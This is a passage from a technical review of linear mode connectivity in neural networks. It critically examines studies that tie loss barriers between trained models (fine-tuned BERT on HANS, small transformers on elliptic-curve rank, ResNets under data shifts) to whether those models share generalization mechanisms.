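| CoLA, other papers | MCC | 0.537 | 0.576 |

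F1 combines the share of true duplicates that a model finds with the share of its "duplicate" answers that are right. The Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) measures how well a model's answers agree with the correct ones. Both are 1 for a perfect model.

The MNLI groups differ by 20 points on HANS-LO but by only half a point on ordinary examples. The correlation between a model's score and its HANS-LO accuracy had a magnitude of 0.67, or 0.70 when Juneja and colleagues calculated the gaps from training examples. One could therefore in principle find the groups without test data. With 256 validation examples instead of 512, the magnitude was 0.65 and the groups stayed the same.

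The other two tasks provide weaker evidence. On QQP, the correlation with the diagnostic score was about as high, at 0.64, but the groups differed by only 0.012 in F1 and both did poorly on PAWS-QQP. On CoLA, all the substantial gaps involved a single model, which had the best diagnostic score of the 48. If diagnostic scores were unrelated to the gaps, that model would have had a 1 in 48 chance of having the best score.

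The correlations are also weaker with ordinary barrier height than with the convexity gap. The correlation with HANS-LO accuracy fell from 0.67 to 0.50. The paper's best results are therefore not about loss barriers in the sense that Lubana and colleagues use.

### Sharpness

A barrier could also arise because shortcut-reliant models lie in narrow dips, where the loss rises steeply in every direction. Some researchers associate such sharp minima with poor generalization, although this is controversial. Juneja and colleagues measured sharpness as

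100 · [max L(θ′) − L(θ)] / [1 + L(θ)],

where the maximum is over all weights θ′ very close to θ. Each weight θᵢ could move by at most 0.00001 · (|θᵢ| + 1), and they searched for the worst combination of moves by gradient steps that raise the loss.

The correlation between sharpness and HANS-LO accuracy was only 0.24, so sharpness accounts for about 6% of the variance, compared with 45% for the score from the convexity gaps. The matched pairs are also evidence against the explanation, because if narrow dips caused the barriers, we would expect barriers between two low-scoring models as well, and there were none.

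### Ordinary accuracy and distance

A more serious alternative to the shortcut explanation is that the gaps may separate slightly less accurate runs from more accurate ones. The group score correlated with ordinary accuracy at 0.74 on MNLI and 0.86 on QQP, in both cases more strongly than with performance on the diagnostic set.

Juneja and colleagues discuss this possibility and give several reasons to doubt it. One is that all 12 models in the smaller MNLI group are at least 1.3 standard deviations below the larger group's average on HANS-LO, while on ordinary accuracy the closest is only 1 standard deviation below. But this comparison depends only on the best model in the smaller group. If we compare group averages instead, ordinary accuracy separates the groups better (by 2.5 standard deviations, against 1.9 for HANS-LO). On QQP, ordinary performance separates the groups better in both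 comparisons, and Juneja and colleagues concede that PAWS-QQP may not capture the real difference between those groups.

The unusual CoLA model is better evidence for their view, though it is only one model. It scored 2.6 standard deviations above the others on the diagnostic set, but its ordinary score was almost the same as theirs. The text gives the ordinary difference as 0.6 standard deviations, but the averages in the table above give 0.06. Either way, this model was not worse at the task in general.

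Juneja and colleagues also note that they measured ordinary accuracy and the convexity gaps on the same validation sets, which could inflate the relationship between them. One could separate the explanations by comparing models from different groups that have the same ordinary accuracy, but Juneja and colleagues do not report such a comparison.

Clusters based on distance in weight space correlate with diagnostic performance about as well as clusters based on the convexity gap. With Euclidean distance between the models' weights, the correlation was 0.60 on MNLI and 0.85 on QQP, compared with 0.67 and 0.64 for the gap. Measuring this distance requires no data and no interpolation. The paper acknowledges that distance might be the property most closely tied to a model's strategy. If so, distance could explain both the barriers and the differences in behaviour, as in the fine-tuning experiments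 of Lubana and colleagues.

They reply that the gap depends on more than distance. If every model lay on the rim of one round hill, the distance between two models would determine the gap between them in the same way for all pairs. But distance increased more steeply with the gap for pairs within a group than for pairs in different groups, though there was no sharp division between the two kinds of pair. This makes the single-hill picture less likely, but it does not show that the gap helps predict behaviour once the distance is known.

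### Whether the groups differ in syntax

Juneja and colleagues describe the smaller MNLI group as bag-of-words, meaning that its models ignore word order, and the larger one as syntax-aware. They base this partly on HANS-LO and partly on the constituent pairs, on which the smaller group tended to do better. They argue that a model that doesn't recognize grammatical units cannot use the constituent shortcut. They also found that accuracy on these pairs was negatively correlated with ordinary accuracy, so a high score more likely reflected a failure to learn syntax than a better strategy.

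This explanation is incomplete. In the pair "If the artist slept, the actor ran" and "The artist slept", every word of the hypothesis is in the premise. A model that used only word overlap would also wrongly predict "entailed", so ignoring syntax would not by itself improve its score.

The detailed results of McCoy and colleagues also show that none of the hundred models ignored word order completely. The models were tested on two kinds of pairs in which the premise contains "unless" and all the words of the hypothesis, and the correct answer is "not entailed". Every model was right on at least 14% of pairs where the hypothesis matches the clause after "unless", such as "Unless the senators ran, the professors recommended the doctor" and "The senators ran". None was right on more than 3% of pairs where the hypothesis matches the other clause, such as "Unless the authors saw the students,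 the doctors resigned" and "The doctors resigned". A bag-of-words model would have little basis for telling the two kinds apart.

Juneja and colleagues considered whether the groups might differ in their sensitivity to word position rather than in their use of syntax. They rejected this because group membership poorly predicted accuracy on the subsequence pairs. But there was little variation to predict, since all hundred models scored between 1% and 14% on these pairs, with a standard deviation of 2 points.

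Part of the variation on HANS may also arise because some models answer "entailed" more often in general. For all three shortcuts, models that did better on the pairs where the shortcut fails did worse on those where it works. This tendency cannot fully explain the difference between the groups, because the smaller group did worse on HANS-LO but better on the constituent pairs.

### Variation within a group

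Group membership is a matter of degree. In the larger group, models near the boundary behaved somewhat more like those in the smaller group. HANS-LO accuracy also varied a lot within the larger group, with a standard deviation of 11 points. The sizes, averages and spreads of the two groups imply that the division into groups accounts for only about 29% of the variance in HANS-LO accuracy across the hundred models. Nearly all the rest is variation within the larger group.

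Sorting the models by HANS-LO accuracy gives essentially the same result as sorting them by connectivity at the two extremes, but not across the whole set. Later authors have sometimes overlooked this. *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023), which compares the hidden activations of the same models, describes the two ways of sorting as essentially equivalent.

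Behaviour also changes on the line between two models of the same group. Between two low-scoring models, the loss on HANS-LO was considerably lower near the middle than at the ends. Juneja and colleagues infer that the low-scoring group's basin contains models that generalize better than the trained ones. But accuracy did not consistently improve, so the averaged models were often just less confident in their wrong answers. For example, if a model's probability for the correct answer rises from 1% to 30%, its loss on that sentence pair falls from 4.6 to 1.2, but its answer is still wrong.

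Low-loss curves were easy to find between high-scoring and low-scoring models, as they were between the image classifiers that used different cues. Along these curves, the loss on MNLI stayed nearly constant while the loss on HANS-LO had peaks.

### Movement between groups during training

To test whether the low-scoring models simply needed more training, Juneja and colleagues compared the QQP models after 15,000 steps, after 25,000 steps, and at the end of training, after 34,110. Some models near the boundary moved from the smaller group towards the larger one, while models near the centre of either group moved closer to that centre. Juneja and colleagues conclude that the basins trap training runs, and suggest that one could predict a model's final strategy from its connections to other models early in training.

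The experiment supports a more limited conclusion. The first of these checkpoints came 44% of the way through training, too late to show how early the groups form. The learning rate was also falling steadily towards zero, which limited how far any model could still move. Continuing to train the low-scoring models at a higher learning rate would better test whether the basins trap them.

### Which inference the groups support

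Among the ten best and worst MNLI models, those with similar HANS-LO accuracy had no barrier between them, as expected if a barrier implies different mechanisms. Those with very different accuracy did have a barrier, as expected if the absence of a barrier implies a shared mechanism. However, this evidence comes only from the extremes of a hundred runs.

Across all hundred models, the evidence mainly supports inferring different mechanisms from a barrier. If the scores within each group roughly follow a bell curve, a model from the larger group and one from the smaller group differ by an average of about 21 points on HANS-LO, compared with about 12 points for two models from the larger group. A large convexity gap is therefore a fairly good sign that two BERT models differ on HANS-LO, but a small gap is weak evidence that they are alike.

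Juneja and colleagues emphasize the inference from no barrier to a shared mechanism, concluding that linear connectivity can indicate shared generalization strategies. They are right that it can, since the low-scoring models are connected to one another and share a weakness. But it would be wrong to conclude that any two connected models generalize in the same way.

Even the better-supported inference is based on a correlation. Nobody changed a model's reliance on lexical overlap to see whether a barrier appeared, so ordinary accuracy and distance remain possible explanations. HANS accuracy is also only a rough substitute for Lubana and colleagues' behavioural criterion, which requires altered versions of the same inputs. Two models with equal HANS-LO accuracy may get different pairs right.

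### Other checkpoints and model sizes

The appendices show that the groups depend on how the models were made. RoBERTa, which has the same architecture as BERT but had more pretraining, did much better than BERT on HANS-LO, with most models scoring roughly 70% to 80%. The convexity gaps between fine-tuned RoBERTa models were about as large as those between BERT models, but no clear groups emerged. Gaps of this size therefore do not always come with a split in behaviour.

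Linear probing then fine-tuning, which trains the final layer first, greatly reduced the gaps for BERT and almost eliminated the groups. But the distribution of HANS-LO accuracy shifted only slightly, so much of the variation in behaviour remained without the division into basins.

Model size affected the barriers most. Juneja and colleagues repeated the interpolation on MNLI with BERT models of four sizes, again choosing models by their HANS-LO accuracy. The smallest models had barriers between all kinds of pairs, even those with similar accuracy. The largest, BERT-large, had none, even between the best and worst models. The clear contrast between matched and mixed pairs appeared in BERT-base, the size used for the main results. Juneja and colleagues do not report the HANS-LO scores of the BERT-large models, so it is unclear how much the connected models differed.

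All of the BERT-base models also come from a single pretraining run. McCoy and colleagues guessed that repeating the pretraining would make the results vary even more. *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization* (2026) supports this with 278 models that differ only in their pretraining seed, the number that sets the initial weights and data order. After fine-tuning on the same task, generalization varied by a factor of 7.2 among models with nearly equal pretraining loss. In a further test of seven of these models, with fourteen fine-tuning seeds each, the fine-tuning seed made much difference only for models on the boundary between good and bad generalization. BERT-base may be one of these boundary cases, and so unusually sensitive to small chance differences during fine-tuning.

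### Newer language models

No published study seems to have repeated the comparison between convexity gaps and diagnostic accuracy on a newer language model. The shortcut is still easy to reproduce in BERT-base. *UNMASK* (2026) reports 84.6% accuracy on MNLI after ordinary training and 9.5% on HANS-LO, with a spread of 9.8 points.

Several studies have measured barriers between newer models, and most have found small ones or none. *On Linear Mode Connectivity of Mixture-of-Experts Architectures* (2025) reports no significant barriers between models with the same starting weights in nearly all of its settings, which include language modelling. According to *Are we Merging the Right Models?* (2026), barriers between specialized language models grow as fine-tuning gets longer but stay moderate. These results agree with the finding that barriers disappear in BERT-large, but they do not show whether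 the connected models use the same shortcuts.

Lee, Lee and Hwang (2026) ran the closest later test in *Localizing Cross-Lingual Generalization in Parameter Space*. They used versions of Llama 3.1, Qwen3 and Gemma 2 with eight or nine billion weights. For each model, they trained one adapter (a small set of additional weights that modifies a frozen model) on 5,000 English examples and others on examples translated into other languages. They then measured performance in each other language along the line between the English adapter and that language's adapter.

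For sentence-pair inference and question answering, the lines were mostly flat. The English adapter did about as well in the other language as the adapter trained on it, and there was no barrier between them. For mathematics, Lee and colleagues report that the adapters mostly failed to connect, but this result comes from only four pairs, because they excluded every case in which training on the other language had made the model worse. Two of the pairs, Llama on Bengali and Qwen on Thai, had a barrier between adapters with similar accuracy. In the other two, Qwen on Bengali and on Swahili, accuracy rose steadily along the line, so there was no barrier. Lee and colleagues still count these two as disconnected because their definition also requires the two adapters to perform equally well.

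Training only the early layers or only the middle layers of the English adapter further, on 500 examples in the other language, connected most of the mathematics pairs. Lee and colleagues infer that the English adapter lacked particular abilities, such as encoding text in the other language. But the added training also made the two adapters' training data more similar, so the result does not isolate a difference in mechanism. A closer equivalent of the BERT experiment would be to train many adapters on the same data with different seeds, then test them on HANS or a harder diagnostic set.

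## Networks that behave alike but have a barrier between them

Among the best and worst BERT models, those with similar HANS-LO accuracy had no barrier between them, which fits the idea that a barrier means different mechanisms. Pairs that behave alike and have a barrier are easy to find, but they are counterexamples to this idea only if they also share a mechanism and no symmetry explains the barrier.

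### Fifty transformers and a rule about elliptic curves

In *Transformers Learn the Mestre-Nagao Heuristic*, Konda (2026) trained 50 small transformers to predict whether an elliptic curve has rank 0 or 1. An elliptic curve is given by an equation such as y² = x³ + ax + b. Its rank is the number of independent solutions in fractions that generate infinitely many others. A curve of rank 0 has finitely many solutions in fractions, and a curve of rank 1 has infinitely many. For each prime p, the Frobenius trace aₚ is p minus the number of solutions of the equation modulo p. Each model received a curve's first 128 traces, scaled to similar sizes.

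Number theorists have an approximate rule for this, the Mestre-Nagao sum:

S = (1/log B) · Σ aₚ · (log p)/p, over primes p below B.

For large B, the sum should be near ½ for curves of rank 0 and near −½ for curves of rank 1. The 50 models differed only in their random seeds and classified about 99% of the curves correctly. Konda examined in detail the model whose predictions were closest to those of the rest. Several of its neurons weighted the traces almost in proportion to (log p)/p.

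Konda then measured accuracy at 21 evenly spaced points on the straight line between each of the 1,225 pairs of models, without aligning their neurons. The barrier, defined as 1 minus the lowest accuracy on the line, ranged from 0.18 to 0.89 with a mean of 0.556, so no pair was linearly connected.

These numbers can't be compared with loss barriers, because accuracy doesn't measure confidence. Suppose a network is right on half the curves. If it gives both answers a probability of 50%, its cross-entropy loss is 0.69. If it gives each answer it chooses a probability of 99%, its loss is 2.3. Konda's barrier would be 0.5 in both cases. Loss can also rise without any change in accuracy. If a network's probability for each correct answer falls from 99% to 51%, its loss rises from 0.01 to 0.67, but it still gives the same answers.

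The two ranks are about equally common, so a network that always gave the same answer would have a barrier of about 0.5. The largest barriers are higher than that. A barrier of 0.89 means that some network on the line was right on only 11% of the curves. Swapping its two answers would have given an accuracy of 89%, so it could still tell the ranks apart but mostly labelled them the wrong way round.

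### How alike the fifty models are

Konda compared the models' behaviour by counting how often two models gave the same answer on the test curves. Pairs agreed on 99.2% of the curves on average, and every pair agreed on more than 98.8%. Konda concludes that the models compute effectively the same function.

High accuracy accounts for most of this agreement. Two models that are each wrong on 0.9% of the curves can disagree on at most 1.8%. The models disagreed on 0.8% on average, which implies that two models share more than half their mistakes. These shared mistakes are better evidence of similarity than the agreement rate, although some curves may be hard for any method. Also, 60% of the test curves have the same traces as a training curve, so agreement on them may only show that both models fitted the training data.

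None of this meets Lubana and colleagues' criterion, which requires altered inputs. The closest test was activation patching, in which Konda replaced a model's activations at one position with those from a curve of the other rank. The overall pattern of results was similar in a sample of the models. In all 50 models, traces at prime positions also received more attention than those at composite positions, but attention did not reliably indicate which traces affected the answer. In the model that Konda studied most closely, the trace for p = 11 received the most attention but was not among the ten with the largest effect on the answer.

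The models may well share a mechanism. If so, they are counterexamples to the unqualified claim that a barrier implies different mechanisms, but not to Conjecture 1, which allows for symmetries. Konda expected large barriers because of these symmetries. *Optimizer-Induced Mode Connectivity* (2026) likewise notes that linear connectivity typically fails in raw weights but often appears once the symmetries are accounted for. Theus and colleagues' vision transformers show this pattern.

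### Copies that start one weight apart

Networks that start from the same weights should have less trouble with neuron order. Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025), in *The Butterfly Effect*, made two copies of a network, changed one slightly, and trained both on the same batches in the same order. They removed all other randomness, so any difference at the end came from the initial change. They compared the trained copies in four ways:

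- the distance between their weights
- the loss barrier on the training data
- the barrier after weight matching
- the similarity of their activations near the output, measured by centered kernel alignment (CKA).

To calculate CKA, let X and Y be tables of the two networks' activations, with a row for each input and a column for each neuron, and subtract each column's mean. Then

CKA = ‖XᵀY‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ · ‖YᵀY‖),

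where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of squared entries. CKA is 1 if the two sets of activations are the same up to a rotation and an overall scale, and 0 if they are uncorrelated. Reordering the neurons doesn't affect it, so it needs no alignment. Kwok and colleagues convert it to an angle, which is 0 for identical activations and π/2 for completely dissimilar ones.

For ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10, changing a single weight at the start of training was enough to produce a barrier. The same changes had much less effect when made after only 0.5% of training. Halfway through training, it took changes about a tenth as large as the initial weights to produce a barrier.

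Most of the measures agreed for these networks. Pairs with higher barriers were further apart in weight space and had less similar activations. Combining the predictions of two copies also helped more when their activations were less similar, which suggests these copies made different mistakes. This pattern did not hold for vision transformers fine-tuned on CIFAR-100.

When Kwok and colleagues fine-tuned BERT on a question-answering inference task, the distance between two models' weights had little or no correlation with the barrier between them. Weight distance therefore does not explain barriers between fine-tuned BERT models in general, although in Juneja and colleagues' experiments it predicted behaviour about as well as the convexity gap did.

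Because weight matching did not lower the barriers between the ResNet-20 copies, Kwok and colleagues infer that the copies had probably learned different functions. They acknowledge that a better reordering might exist, but argue that weight matching usually lowers barriers at least somewhat, even when other methods lower them more. However, they used ResNet-20 at or near its ordinary width, and weight matching is known to leave large barriers between networks of that size.

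The copies are promising candidates for a counterexample, because they had nearly the same starting weights and exactly the same data. The simplicity-bias argument behind Lubana and colleagues' theorem implies that they should have learned the same features. But Kwok and colleagues did not test them on counterfactual inputs. CKA and ensemble accuracy show that the copies differ, but don't show whether they rely on different features of the images.

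### Averaging weakens the signals

Two networks can have a barrier between them even when their neurons are well matched. Jordan, Sedghi and colleagues (2022) found in *REPAIR* that averaging two networks produces a network whose neurons respond less strongly to differences between inputs, which they called variance collapse.

Consider a matched pair of neurons in the first layer. Let X₁ and X₂ be the values that enter their activation functions, each with variance σ², and let r be their correlation across inputs. Halfway along the linear path, the neuron receives (X₁ + X₂)/2, whose variance is

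½(1 + r)σ².

If the neurons respond identically, r is 1 and the variance stays the same. Jordan and colleagues found that r was typically about 0.4 after alignment, which gives 0.7σ², a 30% reduction. The calculation is exact only for the first layer, but reductions can build up through the network. If each layer kept 70% of the variance, less than a tenth would remain after seven layers. In a 35-layer network made by averaging two aligned networks, the variance was almost zero by the last layer, so the network gave nearly the same output for every image.

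REPAIR corrects this by rescaling and shifting each neuron's input in the averaged network. At a fraction t of the way along the path, it sets the input's mean and standard deviation to (1−t) times their values in the first network plus t times their values in the second. This reduced the barrier between aligned networks from 76% to 20% for ResNet-50 on ImageNet. For ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, it reduced the barrier by 90%, to 1.5%.

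Lubana and colleagues' planted-cue experiments lacked a pair of cue-free ResNet-18 networks for comparison, and Jordan and colleagues' ResNet-18 result helps to fill that gap. Their figures imply that two ResNet-18 networks trained on ordinary CIFAR-10 images have a barrier of about 15 percentage points after alignment alone. The two groups trained their networks differently, so the barrier may be a different size under Lubana and colleagues' training. But two aligned ResNet-18 networks can have a substantial barrier even when neither was trained with a planted cue.

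REPAIR's rescaling changes the averaged network's weights, so it does not show that the linear path itself has no barrier. As t goes from 0 to 1, the corrected networks follow a curve between the two ends, which is curved connectivity, though a simple formula gives the curve and no search is needed.

Variance collapse does have some connection to mechanism, since it happens only when matched neurons respond differently. But a low correlation between matched neurons doesn't necessarily mean the networks represent different things. Suppose one network has two neurons that carry uncorrelated signals, a and b, of equal variance, and another has two that carry (a + b)/√2 and (b − a)/√2. Both networks carry the same information, but even the best reordering of the neurons gives matched correlations of only 0.71.

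### Width and depth

For a given alignment method, the barrier also depends on the networks' depth and width. Entezari and colleagues found higher barriers in deeper networks, and Jordan and colleagues attribute the increase after alignment to variance collapse. Wider networks have lower barriers. Researchers used to think that extra width helped mainly by offering more possible reorderings of the neurons, one of which might connect the networks.

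Ito, Yamada and colleagues (2025), in *Do We Really Need Permutations?*, found that very wide networks can be connected without any reordering. They made the layers of standard networks 16 or 32 times wider, trained pairs independently, and averaged each pair's weights. The averaged networks were almost as accurate as the originals, but their loss was still high. Multiplying the outputs by a constant before converting them to probabilities removed most of the excess loss without changing any predicted label. Ito and colleagues chose the constant on a fifth of the test images and measured the loss on the rest.

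| Network and data | Loss barrier without reordering | Loss barrier after weight matching |
|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, MNIST | 0.013 | −0.003 |
| Fully connected, Fashion-MNIST | 0.056 | 0.155 |
| VGG-11, CIFAR-10 | 0.066 | 0.177 |
| ResNet-20, CIFAR-10 | 0.087 | 0.173 |

Weight matching raised the average barrier in three of the four cases. The estimates are rough because each comes from only three pairs, but they show that an alignment algorithm can raise a barrier.

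Ito and colleagues explain the result by how the layers combine. In wide enough networks, the output of layer ℓ at a fraction t of the way along the path is approximately

(1−t)^ℓ times the first network's output plus t^ℓ times the second's.

At the midpoint between two 11-layer networks, the final output is therefore 1/1,024 of the average of the two networks' outputs. This scaling doesn't change which class has the largest output, so the predicted label is the same as for the average. But the outputs are so small that the network gives all the classes nearly equal probability, which makes the loss high. Multiplying the outputs by a constant corrects this.

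The explanation depends on each network's weights responding very little to the other's signals, and does not require the two networks to use the same features. Ito and colleagues link this weak response to the low rank of the weight matrices. When they weakened weight decay, the rank rose and the networks were no longer connected. Changing the width or weight decay could therefore create or remove a barrier between independently trained networks without changing which features they use. But these changes could also affect what the networks learn, so they are not a counterexample by themselves.

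A barrier also cannot always be traced to a particular layer. Adilova, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2023), in *Layer-wise Linear Mode Connectivity*, replaced one layer of a ResNet-18 with the average of that layer in two networks. They found no barrier for any single layer, though averaging the whole networks produced one. When they averaged progressively more layers from either end of the network, the barrier appeared once they reached the middle. The middle layers may differ more between the networks, or the networks may be more sensitive to changes there.

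### A small gain near the ends of the path

The height of the barrier also doesn't describe the rest of the path. In *BUMP*, Kiss, Muntag and colleagues (2026) studied pairs of ResNet-20 networks after weight matching and found that accuracy often rose slightly near both ends before falling towards the middle. They call this rise a "brief unexpected mid-interpolation peak", although it is a peak in accuracy rather than loss and is not at the midpoint. In networks 16 times the usual width, moving a tenth of the way towards the other network raised test accuracy by an average of 0.18 percentage points.

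Kiss and colleagues found no gain when they moved the same distance in a random direction, and accuracy fell slightly when they moved towards a network whose neurons they had not aligned. Matching therefore finds some real correspondence between the networks, even when accuracy drops further along the path. At the usual width and at twice that width, however, the gain was negligible and the barrier remained large after matching.

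The gain does not show that the two networks share a mechanism. On 10,000 test images, the network near the end of the path corrected about 60 of the original network's mistakes and made about 40 new ones. The network it had moved towards classified 41 of the corrected images correctly, but an unrelated third network classified 39 of them correctly. Kiss and colleagues suggest that moving towards another trained network improves the original network's decisions generally, without passing on the other network's particular answers.

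### Equal accuracy with different activations

CKA could replace the missing tests on counterfactual inputs if activations differed exactly when mechanisms did. Mutlu (2026), in *Behavioral Convergence Without Representational Convergence*, compared small convolutional networks that learned the same digits in different orders. One copy learned to recognize 0 to 4 and then 5 to 9, and the other learned 5 to 9 first. Both then trained on all ten digits, with the same images in the same order.

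In 16 of 20 pairs, both networks reached at least 97% accuracy, and their accuracies differed by at most 0.2 percentage points. Their activations still differed, with an average CKA of about 0.86 over two hidden layers. In a separate run of five pairs, the difference remained after 50,000 steps of common training. Mutlu also trained new output layers on the frozen activations from the main experiment. With 500 examples of each digit, these layers were about equally accurate for both networks, so neither network had lost information that the task required.

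However, the matched pairs gave different answers on about 3% of the test images. Across all 20 pairs after 10,000 steps of common training, the error rates averaged 1.4% and 1.5%, and the networks disagreed on 2.7% of images. If these figures come from the same images, both networks were wrong on fewer than 0.2%, so they shared few of their mistakes, whereas pairs of Konda's transformers shared more than half of theirs. Equal accuracy is therefore weak evidence of similar behaviour, let alone of a shared mechanism. Mutlu did not align the weights, so the experiment doesn't show whether a symmetry could remove any barrier between the networks.

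Networks can also have different activations while computing the same function. Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025), in *Not all solutions are created equal*, analysed two-layer linear networks, whose output is W₂W₁x. For any invertible matrix Q, replacing W₁ with QW₁ and W₂ with W₂Q⁻¹ leaves the output unchanged for every input, including counterfactual ones. If Q only rotates the hidden activations, CKA between the two networks stays at 1. If Q stretches some directions more than others, CKA can fall.

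Networks have less of this freedom when they must also keep their weights small. Braun and colleagues proved that, among solutions with the smallest total squared weights, the data fully determine the pattern of similarities between inputs in the hidden layer. They also found that requiring robustness to noise in the weights restricts the activations, while requiring robustness to noise in the inputs does not. A difference in CKA is therefore more informative when the networks are under constraints that restrict their activations, but it still cannot replace a test on counterfactual inputs.

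### Barriers that no symmetry can remove

All these cases are compatible with Conjecture 1, which concerns only barriers that no symmetry of the architecture can remove. Konda did not align the transformers. Kwok and colleagues tried only a few ways of aligning their networks, so the best reordering could leave a smaller barrier than the one they measured after alignment.

REPAIR makes this reply harder to assess. Two ResNet-18 networks trained on the same data keep a barrier of about 15 points after alignment, and rescaling the averaged network removes most of it. But rescaling is not a symmetry, since it changes the function of the network it is applied to. On a strict reading, the part of the barrier it removes still counts, and the two networks should have different mechanisms. Yet the fact that simple rescaling restores nearly all the accuracy suggests that much of the barrier came from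 weakened signals in the averaged network.

The reply also depends on what counts as a symmetry. In *Beyond Structural Symmetries*, Bürgin, Herbst and colleagues (2026) studied networks in which some weights are fixed at random values, so reordering the neurons changes the network's function. They show that approximate symmetries can remain if the inputs occupy only a small part of the input space. For example, a neuron that receives no input from one pixel may be able to recover that pixel's value from correlated pixels. Two neurons with different connections can then do the same job on all the data the network receives.

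In a variation on the network for |x|, each input has two pixels, which are either both 1 or both −1 in the training data. The first neuron reads only the first pixel, the second neuron reads only the second, and the output is the sum of their ReLU responses. The correct output is always 1. The input weights (1, −1) and (−1, 1) both give zero loss, and gradient descent can reach either, depending on the signs of the starting weights. Halfway between these two solutions, both weights are 0, so the output is 0 and the squared loss is 1.

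No exact symmetry connects the two networks. Swapping the neurons' weights is not one, because it changes the output when the pixels differ. But randomizing either pixel raises the mean loss of both networks from 0 to ½, so neither network is invariant to either pixel, and they count as mechanistically similar. If Conjecture 1 allows only for exact symmetries, this is a counterexample. A defender of the conjecture could object that the definition of similarity is too coarse, since one network outputs 2 and the other outputs 0 when the first pixel is 1 and the second is −1.

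Alternatively, the defender could treat any change of weights that preserves the outputs on the training data as a symmetry. That would remove the counterexample but leave the conjecture with almost nothing to explain. Any two networks with the same training outputs would be equivalent, so no barrier between them would count. In the linear boat classifier, for example, moving all the weight from the shape to the background would be a symmetry because it preserves every training output, even though it completely changes the mechanism.

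If only exact symmetries count, researchers can test the conjecture conclusively in very small networks. A single hidden layer of ten neurons has about 3.6 million orderings, and a computer can check them all. Larger networks require imperfect searches, but researchers could test a search algorithm by shuffling the neurons of a trained network, training the shuffled copy a little further, and seeing whether the algorithm recovers the original order. They could also use Bürgin and colleagues' partly fixed networks, which reduce the need for alignment, though approximate symmetries might remain.

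Researchers could turn the one-weight experiment into a direct test by adding a planted cue to the training images and checking whether the two copies respond alike when either the cue or the photograph is randomized. If they do, and a barrier remains after several alignment methods that succeed on shuffled copies, the pair would be strong evidence against Conjecture 1. A defender of the conjecture could still appeal to an undiscovered symmetry.

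## Networks that behave differently with no barrier between them

If two networks have no barrier between them but respond differently to counterfactual inputs, they show that the absence of a barrier does not imply a shared mechanism. The linear boat classifier is a theoretical example. The best place to look for examples among trained networks is in the mistakes made by pairs that researchers already know to be connected.

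### Mistakes within one basin

Hepburn, Zielke and Raulf (2025), in *Linear Mode Connectivity under Data Shifts for Deep Ensembles of Image Classifiers*, measured how often networks from one basin make the same mistakes. They split the CIFAR-10 training images into two halves with the same mix of classes, made two copies of a network with random starting weights, and trained one copy on each half. The loss was nearly constant along the line between the trained copies. They took several networks from this line and combined their predictions. For comparison, they also combined the predictions of networks trained on a single half from different starting weights. These networks had barriers between them.

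For each pair of networks in a group, they counted the test images that both got wrong, and checked whether the two gave the same wrong answer:

| Network | Members of the group | Both wrong, same answer | Both wrong, different answers | Accuracy of the combined predictions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-22 | one basin | 19.7% | 4.5% | 72.2% |
| | different starting weights | 10.5% | 8.1% | 78.2% |
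| VGG-11 | one basin | 19.6% | 4.3% | 72.9% |
| | different starting weights | 11.2% | 7.6% | 78.0% |
| One hidden layer | one basin | 24.5% | 16.5% | 52.4% |
| | different starting weights | 18.5% | 20.6% | 53.8% |

When two ResNet-22 networks from one basin were both wrong, they gave the same answer 81% of the time, compared with 56% for networks with different starting weights. (The formula in the appendix also gives half a point to pairs in which only one network is wrong. But the worked example beside it counts only pairs in which both are wrong, and the accuracies make sense only on that reading.)

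Combining several networks' predictions helps less when the networks make the same mistakes, because the others can't outvote a mistake they share. For both ResNet-22 and VGG-11, combining networks from one basin gave accuracy five to six points lower than combining networks with different starting weights. For networks with one hidden layer, the difference was only 1.4 points. Hepburn and colleagues suggest that it was smaller because even connected copies of these networks are unlike each other. Their weight vectors are nearly at right angles.

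These results suggest that connected networks are more alike than unconnected ones, but the design exaggerates the effect. The networks in the one-basin groups were points on a line between the same two trained networks, so neighbouring ones had similar weights. A fairer comparison would use several separately trained networks that all turned out to be connected. Even so, when two of the ResNet-22 networks in one basin were both wrong, they gave different answers about one time in five.

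### Different training data without a barrier

In another experiment, Hepburn and colleagues made the two halves of the data differ. One half contained 20% of the images from the first five classes and 80% of those from the other five, and the second half contained the rest. The effect depended on the architecture. All these networks used batches of 1,024 images and a learning rate of 0.0001:

| Network | Barrier, balanced halves | Barrier, unbalanced halves | Accuracy change on the line, unbalanced halves |
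|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-11 | 0.0 | 0.0 | +1.6 points |
| VGG-19 | 0.27 | 0.29 | −27.6 points |
| ResNet-22 | 0.15 | 1.95 | −29.0 points |

A network trained on four times as many images of some classes as of others will probably be biased towards the common ones. If so, the two VGG-11 networks had opposite biases and still no barrier between them. The same difference in training data produced a large barrier between the two ResNet-22 networks. Hepburn and colleagues do not break the predictions down by class, so these biases are a guess.

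The optimizer settings also affected the barrier. With balanced halves and the same learning rate, reducing the batch from 1,024 images to 32 raised the barrier between VGG-11 networks from 0 to 1.05. Smaller batches make each SGD step noisier, so the two copies are more likely to drift apart.

Hepburn and colleagues also trained networks on satellite pictures, each network on a single band of light, and tested pairs trained on different bands on pictures from both. The loss barriers were close to zero, but average precision, a measure of how well a network ranks the correct labels, was up to 15 points lower for networks on the line between a pair than for the pair itself. The drop was larger when the two bands were further apart in frequency. Networks trained on different bands may well rely on different features of the land, but the researchers did not test this.

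### Test loss can hide a barrier

In the satellite results and the VGG-19 row, accuracy falls sharply while the loss hardly rises. The most extreme case involved networks with three hidden layers, trained on balanced halves of CIFAR-10 in small batches. The loss barrier was zero, but accuracy on the line between the two networks was about 16 points lower than at the ends.

Hepburn and colleagues attribute this to overfitting. A network that has memorized its training images often gives wrong labels a high probability on new ones. Suppose it gives the correct label a probability of 99.9% on half the test images and 0.1% on the other half. Its accuracy is then 50%, and its average cross-entropy loss is about 3.5. A network that ignores the image and gives all ten classes the same probability has a loss of only 2.3. Moving from the first network to the second would therefore lower the test loss,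 even though accuracy would fall from 50% to 10%.

They found a similar pattern between networks of this kind with different starting weights. On the training images, the loss had a clear barrier and accuracy fell by about 80 points. On the test images, the loss had only a flat stretch instead of a barrier. A missing barrier in test loss is therefore weak evidence that two networks are connected, let alone that they share a mechanism. The definition of linear connectivity requires both networks to be minimizers on the data used to measure the barrier, and overfitted networks are not minimizers on test data.

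### Why averaging helps when errors differ

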